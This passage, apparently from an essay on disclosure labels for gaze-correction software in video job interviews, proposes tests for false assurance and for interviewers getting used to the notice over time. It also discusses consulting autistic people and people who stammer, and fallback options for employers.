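Testing for false assurance requires one more comparison, between interviewers who have been told that the program labels gaze correction and interviewers who have never heard of the labels. Both groups would meet an applicant whose separate gaze-correction software the program does not detect. If the first group is more confident that the eye contact is real, the labeling system has made them easier to mislead.

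The maker should also repeat the comprehension test after interviewers have used the program for several weeks, because people who read the notice on their first call may ignore it by their twentieth. Autistic people and people who stammer should help choose the wording before the tests begin, and should be able to report afterwards whether the notice exposed them or put them off using the tool.

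The tests might show that an individual label helps interviewers recognise when an applicant is reading but also makes them trust attentive applicants less. In that case, the maker should first try to limit gaze correction so that interviewers can see the applicant's glances without a label. If the software can't do that reliably, the employer should turn gaze correction off when unprepared answers matter, and offer applicants who need it another way to be assessed.
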